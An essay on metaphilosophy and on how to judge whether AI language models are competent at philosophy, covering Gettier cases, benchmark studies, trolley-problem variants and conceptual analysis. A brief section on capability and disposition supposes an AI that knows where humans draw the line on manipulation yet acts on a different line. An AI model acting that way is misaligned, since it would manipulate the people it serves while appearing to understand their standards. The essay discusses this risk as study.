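# Metaphilosophy and what philosophical competence would mean for an AI system

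## What metaphilosophy is and why it is asked about machines

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, what methods it uses and what it can achieve. PhilArchive's *Metaphilosophy*, a subject guide edited by the philosopher Jonathan Ichikawa, puts two questions at the centre of the field. The first is whether philosophers discover facts about the world or only sort out words and concepts, and the second is how anyone could learn something that way from an armchair. Michael Lewin (2026), in *Dissent and Unity in Metaphilosophy*, traces the word "metaphilosophy" to the German philosopher Karl Leonhard Reinhold, who used it in 1803, but finds little sign of a discipline before the 1960s.

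The same questions now come up about machines. A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text and then usually train further on human or automated ratings of its answers. Current models can write a philosophy essay on request. Judging whether any of them is good at philosophy is harder, because philosophers don't agree on a standard, and any proposed standard depends on a view of what philosophy is.

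Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, distinguishes philosophy from metaphilosophy. Someone doing philosophy works directly on a confusing question, such as what the right theory of rational choice is, using whatever poorly understood methods are available. Someone doing metaphilosophy tries to understand those methods by asking what the confusing questions have in common, whether anyone could write down part of the procedure, and what people are doing when they slowly become less confused. For example, "Is it wrong to eat pigs?" is a philosophical question, whereas "Does my disgust at the slaughterhouse count as evidence about that?" is a metaphilosophical one. Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) gives a practical reason to care about metaphilosophy. Philosophy is very slow, so it is worth using it to find faster methods, as philosophers did when they turned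 from individual puzzles about nature to how science works.

The line between philosophy and metaphilosophy is not sharp, since metaphilosophy is itself philosophy and people bring their own philosophical commitments to it. Lewin argues that nobody does it from a neutral position. For example, Albert Camus, who was preoccupied with absurdity, held that the one serious philosophical problem is whether life is worth living. Rudolf Carnap, a logician critical of metaphysics, said in 1934 that philosophy is the theory of science. By 1963 he had stopped trying to define "philosophy" and thought every attempt more or less artificial.

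### Three definitions of philosophy

Carnap's warning applies to the definitions that people now use when they argue about AI, though each of them picks out something real.

Wei Dai defines philosophy as what people do with questions for which no field has a serviceable, explicit method. Mathematicians have proof and chemists have the laboratory, but nobody has anything comparable for free will. The definition explains why physics stopped counting as philosophy when people found reliable ways of doing it. But it covers too much. How to bring up a shy child is a confusing question with no established method, and few people would call it philosophy. The definition also leaves out work that philosophers do with explicit methods, such as proving theorems in logic. And if a question stops being philosophical once somebody finds a method for it, then "philosophy is hard" is close to true by definition.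 A machine that found such methods would reduce the number of philosophical questions without making philosophy any easier.

Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, holds that philosophy is one science among others. Like mathematics, it is not a natural science, but on his view it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. This view fits the ordinary work of the profession, where thousands of people make small contributions that others check and build on. It doesn't fit Camus well, or anyone who turns to philosophy for a way to live rather than for knowledge. Lewin objects that Williamson draws his authors and topics from analytic philosophy, the argument-centred tradition that dominates English-speaking universities, and so describes only that tradition. Calling philosophy a science also leaves open how quickly a mistake in it leads to visible failure, because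 sciences differ enormously in this respect, and someone who wants to automate philosophy needs to know.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered a third account in January 2026. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes philosophers as extending human concepts to unfamiliar cases. People learn words like "knowledge" or "honest" from a limited range of examples, then encounter cases that are unlike those examples and that the examples do not settle. Engineers call such cases out-of-distribution. This account covers conceptual analysis and a good deal of ethics, but leaves out the parts of philosophy that propose new concepts or try to fit the results of the sciences into one picture of the world. Carlsmith acknowledges this and presents concept extension as one of several things philosophers do.

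These definitions lead to different expectations about AI. If Williamson is right, the abilities that let a system do science should largely carry over to philosophy. The leftover definition gives no particular reason to expect that. If Carlsmith is right, philosophy is hardly a specialist subject for an AI system, because any system that has to apply "honest" or "harmful" in a new situation is already doing some philosophy.

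### Knowledge and the ten coins

The standard example of philosophical method concerns the question of what knowledge is. One answer takes the form of an analysis: a list of conditions, each of them necessary and all of them together sufficient, for a concept to apply. The analysis of knowledge as justified true belief runs as follows. A person S knows that p if and only if

1. p is true;
2. S believes that p;
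3. S has justification for believing that p.

Each condition is necessary, because nobody can know something that is false or that they don't believe, and a lucky guess is not knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, the theory was first stated in the twentieth century, by its attackers, and the story philosophers often tell, that everyone had held it since antiquity, is a convenient fiction.

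The most famous attack came from Edmund Gettier in 1963. In his paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket.

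Smith's belief is therefore true, and he is justified in holding it. But Gettier points out that Smith does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make the belief true, while he formed it by counting the coins in Jones's pocket.

The story is a thought experiment, an imagined situation described in enough detail to ask what is true in it. It serves as a counterexample, a case that a general claim gets wrong. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Gettier Problem and the Definition of Knowledge* (2014) explains that counterexamples to an analysis can work in two ways. Some are instances of the concept that fail a condition, which shows that the condition is not necessary. Gettier's is the other kind, because Smith meets every condition and still lacks knowledge, which shows that the conditions are not sufficient.

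Around the thought experiment there is an argument, a set of premises meant to support a conclusion:

- If the analysis is correct, anyone with a justified true belief has knowledge.
- Smith has a justified true belief that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.
- Smith does not know this.
- So the analysis is not correct.

The conclusion follows, so a defender of the analysis has to reject a premise. The second premise depends on two assumptions that Gettier states: that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over when someone deduces one thing from another. A defender could require justification to guarantee truth, but then almost nobody would be justified in believing anything. The third premise has no further argument behind it. Most readers simply judge that Smith does not know. Philosophers call such a judgement an intuition,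 and Hetherington (2016), in *Gettier problem*, reports that some of them now doubt whether these intuitions have the support everyone assumed.

Most epistemologists accepted the verdict and tried to repair the analysis with a fourth condition. An obvious candidate is the "no false lemmas" condition, which says that S must not have inferred the belief from anything false (a lemma is an intermediate step in a proof). This handles the case of Smith, who reasoned from the false claim that Jones would get the job, but it does not handle a case from Roderick Chisholm. A man looks into a field, sees what looks exactly like a sheep, and believes there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep stands elsewhere in the field, out of his sight. He formed his belief just by looking, without inferring it from anything, so it meets the fourth condition. The belief is also true and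 justified, but he does not seem to know that there is a sheep in the field.

One can reply that the man tacitly assumed "that animal is a sheep", and that tacit assumptions count as lemmas too. But false steps are sometimes harmless. Ted Warfield imagines a speaker who counts 53 people in the room and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He has counted one person twice, so there are actually 52. His premise is false, but surely he still knows that he has enough handouts. So the repaired analysis accepts a case it should exclude, and reading the repair more strictly doesn't help with the cases it wrongly excludes.

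Robert Nozick instead required, as part of his theory, that the belief track the truth, meaning that if p were false, S would not believe it. Smith fails this test. If Smith had been carrying nine coins, the man who got the job would not have had ten, but Smith would still have believed that he did. The man in the field also fails, since the dog would have fooled him with or without a sheep nearby. But some people who do know things fail too. In an example of Ernest Sosa's, someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall building and soon afterwards believes that it has reached the basement. Ordinarily he knows this, yet he would have believed it even if the bag had snagged on the way down.

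Philosophers have proposed many more repairs and counterexamples. No analysis has won wide acceptance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and some epistemologists, including Williamson, doubt that knowledge has an analysis at all. Philosophers have still made some progress, since they now know that the three conditions are not enough and, in some detail, why the natural fixes fail, but they have not answered their original question.

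### Training a model without an answer key

Max Noichl briefly explains how language models work in *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (Daily Nous, 2026). Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These numbers start out random. As the text passes through the model, a process called attention adjusts each token's numbers based on the tokens around it, and the model uses the result to predict the next token. Training compares the prediction with the token that came next, changes the model's numbers slightly to make a better prediction more likely, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

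At this stage the model has a ground truth, meaning an independently known correct answer against which a reasoner's output can be checked. That answer is the next token in the text, so it is only a truth about what somebody wrote. A model trained on the epistemology literature will very likely answer that Smith does not know, because textbooks have given that answer for decades. The same training would have produced the opposite answer if the textbooks had contained it.

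Developers then train the model further on ratings of its answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do much of the rating by checking proofs or running code. No similar check exists for answers to the question of what knowledge is. Carlsmith compares philosophy with forecasting, where people also argue about things that nobody can check yet. Forecasters can at least practise on short-range predictions and see how they turn out, but philosophers, especially in ethics, never get that kind of feedback. One can observe that philosophers agree about Smith, but they could still be wrong.

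Wei Dai contrasts mathematics and philosophy as forms of debate. A proof ends a mathematical dispute, perhaps after a round or two of finding and fixing errors, but no fixed number of rounds seems to be enough in philosophy. He compares philosophy to an idealised computer that may keep editing its own output forever. If the edits eventually stop at the right answer, the computer has solved the problem, but an observer never knows whether the current output is final.

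A developer who tried to train a model to imitate good philosophers would face several problems. Wei Dai divides what philosophers do into three parts: they propose ideas and arguments, they evaluate them, and they undergo mental changes that affect how they do both. A model might learn evaluation from examples, but original proposals are rare, so there is little data on them, and nobody can observe the mental changes. Without an independent account of good reasoning, there is also no way to confirm that the imitation is close enough. A commenter on his essay suggested building increasingly good models of philosophy and testing them against each other and against human reasoning the models had not seen. This would catch some errors, but Wei Dai replied that the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody yet knows exist, so nobody would think to test them there.

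This is why out-of-distribution cases matter so much. Knowledge and justified true belief rarely differ in everyday life, so people using the word "know" never had to choose between them until Gettier described a case that forced the choice. Carlsmith gives an example with more at stake, the concept of manipulation. People have a rough grasp of it from dealing with advertisers, salesmen and each other, but they have no experience with an AI system that is far better than any human at predicting how a listener will react to each possible phrasing. Such a system may not be able to settle a doubtful case by asking, because if one phrasing of the question would get a yes and another a no, choosing between them may itself be manipulative.

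Carlsmith also suspects that for some such cases no answer is objectively correct. He therefore uses "human-like philosophy" to mean the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, whether or not it is objectively correct. Wei Dai objected in the comments that humans disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy has to be wrong. A developer would then have to impose one tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce all of them, and Wei Dai finds neither option attractive.

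### The situation in late 2026

Little depended on these questions outside seminars and web forums until AI systems recently began to write philosophy that got published. Noichl ran a detector over 11,957 published papers and estimated that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, ranging from polishing to wholesale generation. The estimate varies with the detector and its settings. In August the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. The philosopher Goldstein, who supplied the thesis, explained the arrangement in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*. Within weeks the journal had prohibited AI-authored content, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. AI companies have also been hiring philosophers. Hindustan Times' *Why big AI labs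 are hiring so many philosophers* describes Amanda Askell at Anthropic, who led the writing of the 78-page "constitution" of principles for Claude, and Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind. Some researchers now treat automating philosophy as a problem to work on, and Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, lists efforts to measure how well AI systems do philosophy. Seth Lazar, an associate editor of *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, takes it as given in Weinberg's *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (2026) that these systems can "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper", that is, produce one at the first attempt.

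## Fluency and competence in philosophy

Editors could once treat clear philosophical prose as evidence of sound reasoning, because people rarely learn to write clearly about free will without also learning to follow an argument about it. This inference is weaker for language models. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that a text gives less reason to take a view seriously when a model wrote it than when an expert did, even if the words are identical. Strohmaier (2026) writes in *AI for Philosophy* that journals already receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality.

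Fluency is the ability to produce text that reads like good philosophy, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Philosophical competence is the reliable ability to make progress on philosophical questions, including unfamiliar ones, and to recognise when a question is defective. Many good philosophers have both, but most ways of checking for competence involve reading what somebody wrote, so fluency can be mistaken for competence. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a similar problem in cognitive science, the gap between performance and competence. Doing well on a task is evidence of an underlying ability, but further facts can undermine that evidence.

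### Accurate, adroit and apt answers

In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Ernest Sosa distinguishes successes that come from ability from those that don't. He calls an archer's shot accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. Suppose a gust blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit the target only because of the second gust. Sosa holds that knowledge is apt belief. On his account, Smith reasoned well and reached a true belief but didn't have knowledge, because the belief was true thanks to the coins that happened to be in his own pocket.

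The same distinction applies to answers in philosophy. Suppose someone asks whether the "no false lemmas" condition repairs the analysis of knowledge. The accurate answer is no. The answer is adroit if the writer shows some skill in reaching it, perhaps by looking for a belief that nobody inferred from anything. If the writer finds a case like the sheep in the field and says no because of it, the answer is apt. But the writer might instead construct a careful case that contains a false lemma. Then the answer is accurate and adroit but not apt, because the case doesn't support it.

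On this approach, competence is reliable success that comes from the ability itself. A single apt answer is not enough, since even a weak philosopher can occasionally give one. Three hard cases challenge the rest of the definition.

The philosopher Ned Block described the first of them in 1981. If a conversation lasts at most an hour, people could type only finitely many conversations, though the number is enormous. Suppose a team of programmers writes down every one in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time a person types a line, the machine just finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

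This machine would meet the requirement of reliability, because it would answer philosophical questions as well as its programmers could, every time. It could answer unfamiliar questions too, since the table has an entry for anything a person could type in the hour. But it fails the requirement that success come from the ability itself. The machine is able to look things up, and its answers are good because the programmers were good at philosophy. If competence were just a dependable tendency to succeed, the machine would have it, but so would someone who repeats a philosopher's answers heard through an earpiece, which seems wrong.

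So the definition makes it matter how a system produces its answers, and no amount of output from Block's machine would settle that. Real systems are easier to test. Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorise some of their training text word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that was not in the training data. A tester can therefore hope to find questions whose answers the model has not stored.

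The question of who deserves the credit also arises in practice, because people often guide the models. Goldstein, for example, supplied the thesis of the article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. The *AI Philosophy Competition*, which is open for submissions until 31 October 2026, accepts mainly AI-generated essays and allows some human guidance. Entrants must explain how they produced each essay, which gives the judges some chance of telling whose ability produced a good argument.

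The second hard case is a model that repeats the textbook reply. Asked whether Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, it says no and gives the usual reason. That answer is apt if the question was what epistemologists say about Smith, because that question calls for recall. If the question was whether Smith knows, the answer is accurate, but nobody can yet tell whether it is apt. The same is true of a first-year student who repeats the lecture, so a sensible teacher asks a different question. Suppose Smith has also counted the ten coins in his own pocket, and reasons that whoever gets the job has ten coins because he and Jones are the only applicants. Now he does know, or at least the usual reason for denying it no longer applies, but someone who has only learned the verdict will still say no.

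In the third case, a model gives a bad argument for a true conclusion. It says that torturing cats for fun is wrong because it is illegal and everything illegal is wrong. The conclusion follows, but the second premise is false. American federal law in the 1850s prohibited helping people escape from slavery, so the premise implies that helping them was wrong. The model's answer is accurate without being adroit. But people are usually surer that cruelty is wrong than they are of any reason they give for it, and a model may likewise have reached its verdict without using the argument it printed. The bad argument therefore shows that the system is poor at giving reasons, but not that its judgements about cruelty are unreliable.

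Philosophers have no answer key, so they must judge whether a conclusion is right by the quality of the reasoning behind it. That makes fluency more misleading in philosophy than in a field like arithmetic, where a confident wrong answer is still easy to catch.

### Changing one detail of the trolley problem

A simple way to separate recall from reasoning is to take a well-known puzzle and change a detail that matters. The trolley problem is a natural choice. Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson gave it its familiar form. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and you can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person. Most people judge that you may pull the lever, but that you may not push a heavy man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. The problem is to explain this difference, given that either act would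 kill one person and save five.

In one version of the trolley problem, the five people on the main track are already dead. Pulling the lever would kill someone and save nobody, so it would be wrong. People have used this version to test chatbots. A model that only matches the prompt to the original puzzle will weigh five lives against one and may recommend pulling the lever.

More generally, Millière and Buckner report that models' successes are often brittle, and that superficial changes to a task's phrasing or structure can make performance collapse. They explain that a model can do well on a test without being competent, either because it saw the test items or similar ones in training, or because it relies on a statistical pattern that happens to correlate with the right answer.

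Linguists have a careful version of the same test. They give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A model that just matches the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", will wrongly favor "is". The famous wording in the altered trolley problem is a similarly misleading cue. Language models do well on the grammatical test. Millière and Buckner cite models that were trained only on sentences with the verb right next to its subject and still got the agreement right when many words separated the two. In another experiment, researchers erased the information about singular and plural inside a model and its agreement got worse, which is strong evidence that it had been using that information. The suspicion of mere pattern matching can therefore be mistaken, so it needs to be tested in philosophy too.

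A decent experiment would need more than the one altered trolley problem. It should include a change that doesn't matter, such as making the five people bakers, to see whether the model keeps its answer. It should also test the decisive change, that the five are already dead, in an unfamiliar setting, such as opening a floodgate that would drown one person to protect five corpses. If a model handles the floodgate but not the trolley, it can do the reasoning but the famous wording misleads it. If it fails both, it probably can't do the reasoning. If it passes only the trolley version, it may have seen that version before, since people have been posting it online.

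Failing doesn't prove incompetence either. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say two, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Millière and Buckner argue more generally that factors unrelated to an ability can hide it. A model might also assume, sometimes correctly, that the user meant the standard puzzle and mistyped it.

Other tests require models to do philosophical work rather than avoid a trap. Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a language model propose counterexamples to a definition while another copy repaired the definition, over thousands of rounds and 20 concepts. Epistemologists have been doing roughly this since Gettier. Expert judges rejected many of the counterexamples as invalid, so the models could evidently produce the form of a counterexample more reliably than a valid one. We would need the failure rate of human philosophers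 under the same conditions to judge how bad this is, since they also propose plenty of counterexamples that don't work.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested twelve leading models on a small benchmark on applying a moral principle. The models had to pick out what matters in a situation and lay out the steps from premises to a verdict. To check whether the benchmark measured reasoning or only format, the researchers ran further experiments on the output format, the framing of the question, and whether the source excerpt in the prompt mattered. They were right to check these things, because if the layout of an answer affects its score, a fluent model can gain marks without reasoning well, and a model that reasons well can lose them.

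### Capability and disposition

Suppose a model given a trolley problem recommends pulling the lever to save five people who are already dead, then gets everything right once the user says "read it again". It had the ability to reason about the case but didn't use it. Carlsmith's distinction between capability and disposition fits this example, though he has larger ones in mind. Capability means being good at human-like philosophy, and disposition means actually doing it rather than some other kind. A system might know exactly where people would, on reflection, draw the line between persuasion and manipulation, and still use a different line.

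Carlsmith expects AI systems to become capable at philosophy by default, at least eventually, because a system that is better than humans across the board is also better at philosophy. He therefore thinks disposition should be the main concern. He doesn't require a perfect match with human thinking. An AI system with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", could still behave honestly in the cases that matter.

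The argument about capability holds almost by definition for a system that surpasses humans at everything, but it doesn't settle the order in which the abilities arrive. Carlsmith accepts that the timing could matter, since people may want help with philosophical questions from earlier systems. Wei Dai is more worried. In his reply, he asks what happens if AI systems overtake people in most areas while their philosophy lags behind or comes out distorted, since by then it may be too late to stop. He later thought of one narrow way out, in which the systems notice that they are bad at philosophy and understand the implications, but he doubts that they will do so by default. He also warns that an AI system may look competent without having learned all the important parts of human philosophy.

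Carlsmith's split doesn't help with that last worry. A system that lacks the capability and one that has it but isn't using it may produce the same fluent essay, and a reader of the essay can't tell which problem needs fixing. It is also unclear which side of the split covers the ability to recognise a defective question. In *Knowing Full Well* (2011), Sosa adds to his account of archery the judgement of a hunter who chooses which shots are worth taking. Someone could be excellent at answering questions and still be poor at noticing that a question has no answer. That could be a missing capability or a disposition to answer whatever anyone asks, and the remedy would be different in each case.

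Some people who worry about the long-term risks of AI instead count a system as philosophically competent if it wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, through philosophical error. This definition covers both capability and disposition, since a flaw in either could lead to disaster, and it doesn't depend on how well the system writes essays.

But this definition sets a strange standard. A pocket calculator meets it, and so does a system that makes terrible philosophical mistakes but has no power to act on them, or has a human supervisor who catches them in time. Carlsmith observes that people get philosophical questions wrong constantly, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether some remark was dishonest, and that these mistakes are existential only if they lead people permanently down the wrong path. A system could be wrong about knowledge, free will and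 most of ethics without doing that. Nor can anyone test for the property directly, short of releasing the system and waiting to see what happens. And to show after a catastrophe that philosophical error had caused it, people would need to know what good philosophical reasoning looks like, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Did the philosophers move the standard?

In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser published an experiment with a version of GPT-3 that they had trained further on the works of Daniel Dennett. For each of ten questions, experts on Dennett tried to pick out his real answer from a set that also included four answers by the model. They chose correctly about half the time, compared with the one time in five expected from guessing. The experiment tested imitation, so the experts didn't need to judge whether any of the answers was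 good.

In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) did assess the quality of answers to philosophical questions. They followed 16 people in philosophy from 2023 to 2025, including nine who were students and four who were professors at the start. Each year the participants proposed questions that they thought would best distinguish a human from a machine. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one of these questions, chosen at random, and a then-current OpenAI model answered all of them, each in a new session. The participants then rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them, using a rubric they had designed with a maximum score of 5.

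| Year | Model | Model's mean score | Professors' mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025 the model scored higher than the professors on all six parts of the rubric. The gap was widest for coherence, at 4.7 against 4.0, and narrowest for originality, at 3.8 against 3.6. Meng and colleagues report averages without significance tests, and the human scores come from only eleven answers a year, by professors who may have drawn questions outside their field. I wouldn't put much weight on a difference of 0.2, but the rise from 2.85 to 4.35 is harder to dismiss.

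In the interviews, the same people's views shifted in the opposite direction. In 2023 one professor dismissed ChatGPT as a "sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most participants accepted it as an assistant for tasks such as sorting through definitions. In 2025 they said it could do formal logic and reproduce knowledge but did not do real philosophy, which they now said requires things like lived experience, commitment to values and a willingness to question the premises.

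Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, suggests that the participants may have changed their criteria to exclude the machine, or that their experience with it may have made them think harder about what philosophy is. He suspects that both happened to some degree.

Adding a condition after a surprise can be legitimate. Epistemologists did it after Gettier because they could point to a belief that met the old conditions and plainly wasn't knowledge. The participants could justify a new condition in the same way if they had an answer that scored well on their rubric but that they recognised as bad philosophy, still without knowing its source. Meng and colleagues don't report one. The closest case is a student's account of attacking a model's argument for free will with a reductio, an argument that derives an absurdity from the opponent's view. He said the model returned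 to its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory, and he complained that it didn't feel the "pressure" of an argument. He knew he was talking to a machine, which may have biased his judgement. But the blind ratings concerned separate answers, each from a new session, so they could easily have missed a weakness that shows up over several rounds of objections.

Similar complaints predate the model's good scores. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 21 professional philosophers, who did not find the models useful for critical thinking, partly because the models lacked memory, beliefs and consistency. Even an enthusiast in Daily Nous' *GPT could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024) admitted that GPT could contradict itself within a few lines. She was pleased that it accepted criticism and improved its answer,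 but that is only a virtue if it would have resisted bad criticism.

So the demand that a philosopher hold a position under pressure, and give it up for good reasons, looks like a real refinement, since it applies to humans as well and a tester could check it. The demand for lived experience is harder to justify. Laas makes the best case for it that I know of in *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, a radio commentary on automating philosophy. He argues that when Epicurus says pleasure is the meaning of life, he speaks from the felt experience of a creature like us, which gives some hope that his answer will help us live well. That is a reason to trust Epicurus about how to live, but it's much less clearly a reason to mark down an argument about causation. The participants also couldn't detect the missing experience when they rated the answers blind, so I think they moved the standard when they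 asked for it.

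## Accounts of philosophical method

Philosophical competence would be easier to test if philosophers followed a method with explicit steps, because a tester could then check the steps as well as the answer. Philosophers have proposed several such methods, but for different purposes. A method for finding out what a word means, for example, may not help someone who wants a better word. *Metaphilosophical Themes* (Pettersson, 2019) describes rival conceptions of philosophy that differ over its topics, methods and purposes.

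### Conceptual analysis

The attempts to define knowledge are examples of conceptual analysis, which Frank Jackson defended in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). As Balog (2001) explains in *Commentary on Frank Jackson's From Metaphysics to Ethics*, Jackson thinks metaphysicians should propose which facts are fundamental and then locate the other facts among them. Physicalists, for example, hold that a complete description of the world in the language of physics would settle every other truth. That description wouldn't contain the word "water", so they have to explain how it settles where the water is.

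Jackson starts from judgements about possible cases. Most people judge, for example, that if the clear, drinkable liquid in our rivers turned out to be some compound other than H2O, then water would be that compound. The analyst collects many such judgements and looks for the hypothesis that best explains them, perhaps that "water" stands for whatever actually fills our rivers and falls as rain. Scientists report that H2O does those things and that it covers most of the Earth, so it follows that water covers most of the Earth. Only the premise about what "water" stands for comes from reflection rather than observation. The analysis succeeds if it agrees with people's judgements about cases and lets someone deduce the facts about water from the physical facts.

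That premise has to be something like an analytic truth, a sentence that is true because of what its words mean, as "all bachelors are unmarried" seems to be. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American logician W. V. Quine argued that nobody had explained this notion. We could define a sentence as analytic if swapping synonyms turns it into a truth of logic, as "all bachelors are unmarried" becomes "all unmarried men are unmarried". That definition requires an explanation of synonyms, which might be words that we can always swap without making a true sentence false, even in sentences containing "necessarily". But Quine thought "necessarily" made sense here only to someone who already understood "analytic", so the explanation is circular.

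Quine held that people could give up any sentence they accept, given enough contrary experience. For example, "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", so when physicists split atoms, they either discovered something about atoms or changed what the word meant. If there is no fact about which they did, an analyst can't separate the concept of an atom from common beliefs about atoms.

H. P. Grice and Peter Strawson replied to Quine in 1956 that people can tell in practice whether a statement is true by meaning alone or depends on facts about the world. If a man claims that a three-year-old understands an advanced theory in logic, we don't believe him. If he claims that the three-year-old is an adult, we don't know what he means. People sort new examples like these in the same way without having learned a list, so Grice and Strawson concluded that they must be responding to a real distinction.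 But "knowledge" may be less like "adult" than like "atom", which was defined as something indivisible until physicists discovered that atoms have parts.

A more practical reason to doubt conceptual analysis is that proposed definitions, including those of knowledge, have a poor record. Defenders can reply that analysis doesn't have to produce definitions. They can treat a concept as a pattern of verdicts about cases. A speaker may be able to give these verdicts without being able to state the conditions for applying the concept, just as people speak grammatically without being able to write a grammar. But a long list of verdicts about knowledge doesn't explain much about it. Defenders also have to explain why judging imaginary cases should give us knowledge at all. *Conceptual and Linguistic Analysis* argues that any plausible explanation will trace the truths found this way back to facts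 about meaning, which brings back Quine's problem.

A language model could do a lot of this work, because it learns words from an enormous record of how people use them. But the method has no rule for when to stop, and a model would need to distinguish what a word means from what people usually believe about the thing it names.

### Explication and conceptual engineering

Jackson suspects that the ordinary concept of free action conflicts with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. He suggests a slightly different concept that is compatible with determinism and close enough to the ordinary one to serve the same purpose when people decide whom to blame, so he doesn't conclude that determinism would rule out every kind of freedom that matters. In suggesting this concept, he moves from analysing the ordinary one to replacing it.

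Carnap thought that replacing concepts was a large part of philosophers' work. He called it explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that does the same work better. In his best-known example, which Gustafsson (2007) retells, people once classed whales and seals as fish. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one, which Carnap called *piscis* to avoid confusion. In a simplified version, a *piscis* is a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate. (This would let in sea turtles, so a real definition needs more.)

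The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* gives Carnap's four criteria for a good replacement, all of them matters of degree:

- **Similarity.** People can use the new concept for the purposes that matter. Trout and herring are still in, but whales can go.
- **Exactness.** The rules for using the new concept are clearer.
- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept helps people state general laws. Zoologists can say more about cold-blooded vertebrates with gills than about everything that swims.
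- **Simplicity.** If two candidates do equally well otherwise, the simpler one wins.

Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, points out that Carnap's example of replacing "fish" with *piscis* doesn't quite fit Carnap's criteria. *Piscis* would be an improvement even if it were just as vague as "fish", because zoologists wanted a concept with a different boundary. Brun therefore requires only that the new concept be no vaguer than the old one. He also turns Carnap's remarks into a four-step recipe, which he illustrates with mineralogists' scale of hardness.

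1. Identify the task. Mineralogists want to know when one mineral is harder than another, in the sense of resisting scratches rather than bending or breaking, so that they can identify minerals.
2. Set the conditions that a good answer must meet. Diamond has to come out harder than most minerals, and talc as not hard at all. If one mineral is harder than a second, the second can't also be harder than the first. The test should cover all minerals and be easy to use, even if this makes it less precise.
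3. Introduce the new concept. One mineral is harder than another if it scratches the other and leaves a visible mark.
4. Assess the result. The definition does very well, except that some minerals resist scratching more in one direction than in another. A knife scratches kyanite along the length of the crystal but not across it. Brun thinks the definition's other merits outweigh this problem.

Carnap's work on confirmation applies the same method to a philosophical problem. Scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, but Carl Hempel noticed that two principles about confirmation that look plausible together imply that anything confirms anything. The first is that evidence that confirms a statement also confirms whatever follows from that statement. The second is that the evidence also confirms any stronger statement that implies the original one. Let E be "it is raining in Oslo" and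 X be "the moon is made of cheese". E surely confirms E, so by the second principle it confirms the stronger statement "E and X". X follows from "E and X", so by the first principle E also confirms X.

Carnap replaced the single concept with two. P(H) denotes the probability of a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) denotes its probability given the evidence E.

- E *absolutely* confirms H if P(H | E) is above some threshold, say 0.9.
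- E *incrementally* confirms H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H).

Evidence can confirm a hypothesis incrementally without confirming it absolutely. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. A positive result raises the probability that someone has the disease from 0.1% to only about 2%. In the Oslo argument, the rain makes "E and X" a little more probable but still very improbable, so the step to "E and X" works only for incremental confirmation. The step from "E and X" to X works only for absolute confirmation, so the argument fails because neither concept supports both steps.

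Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the typical philosophical problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is vague and ambiguous, so nothing is lost if they disappear when the language improves. This seems right about confirmation, where the paradox came from treating two ideas as one. It is less convincing about free will, because someone who wonders whether he deserves his punishment isn't asking about a related concept.

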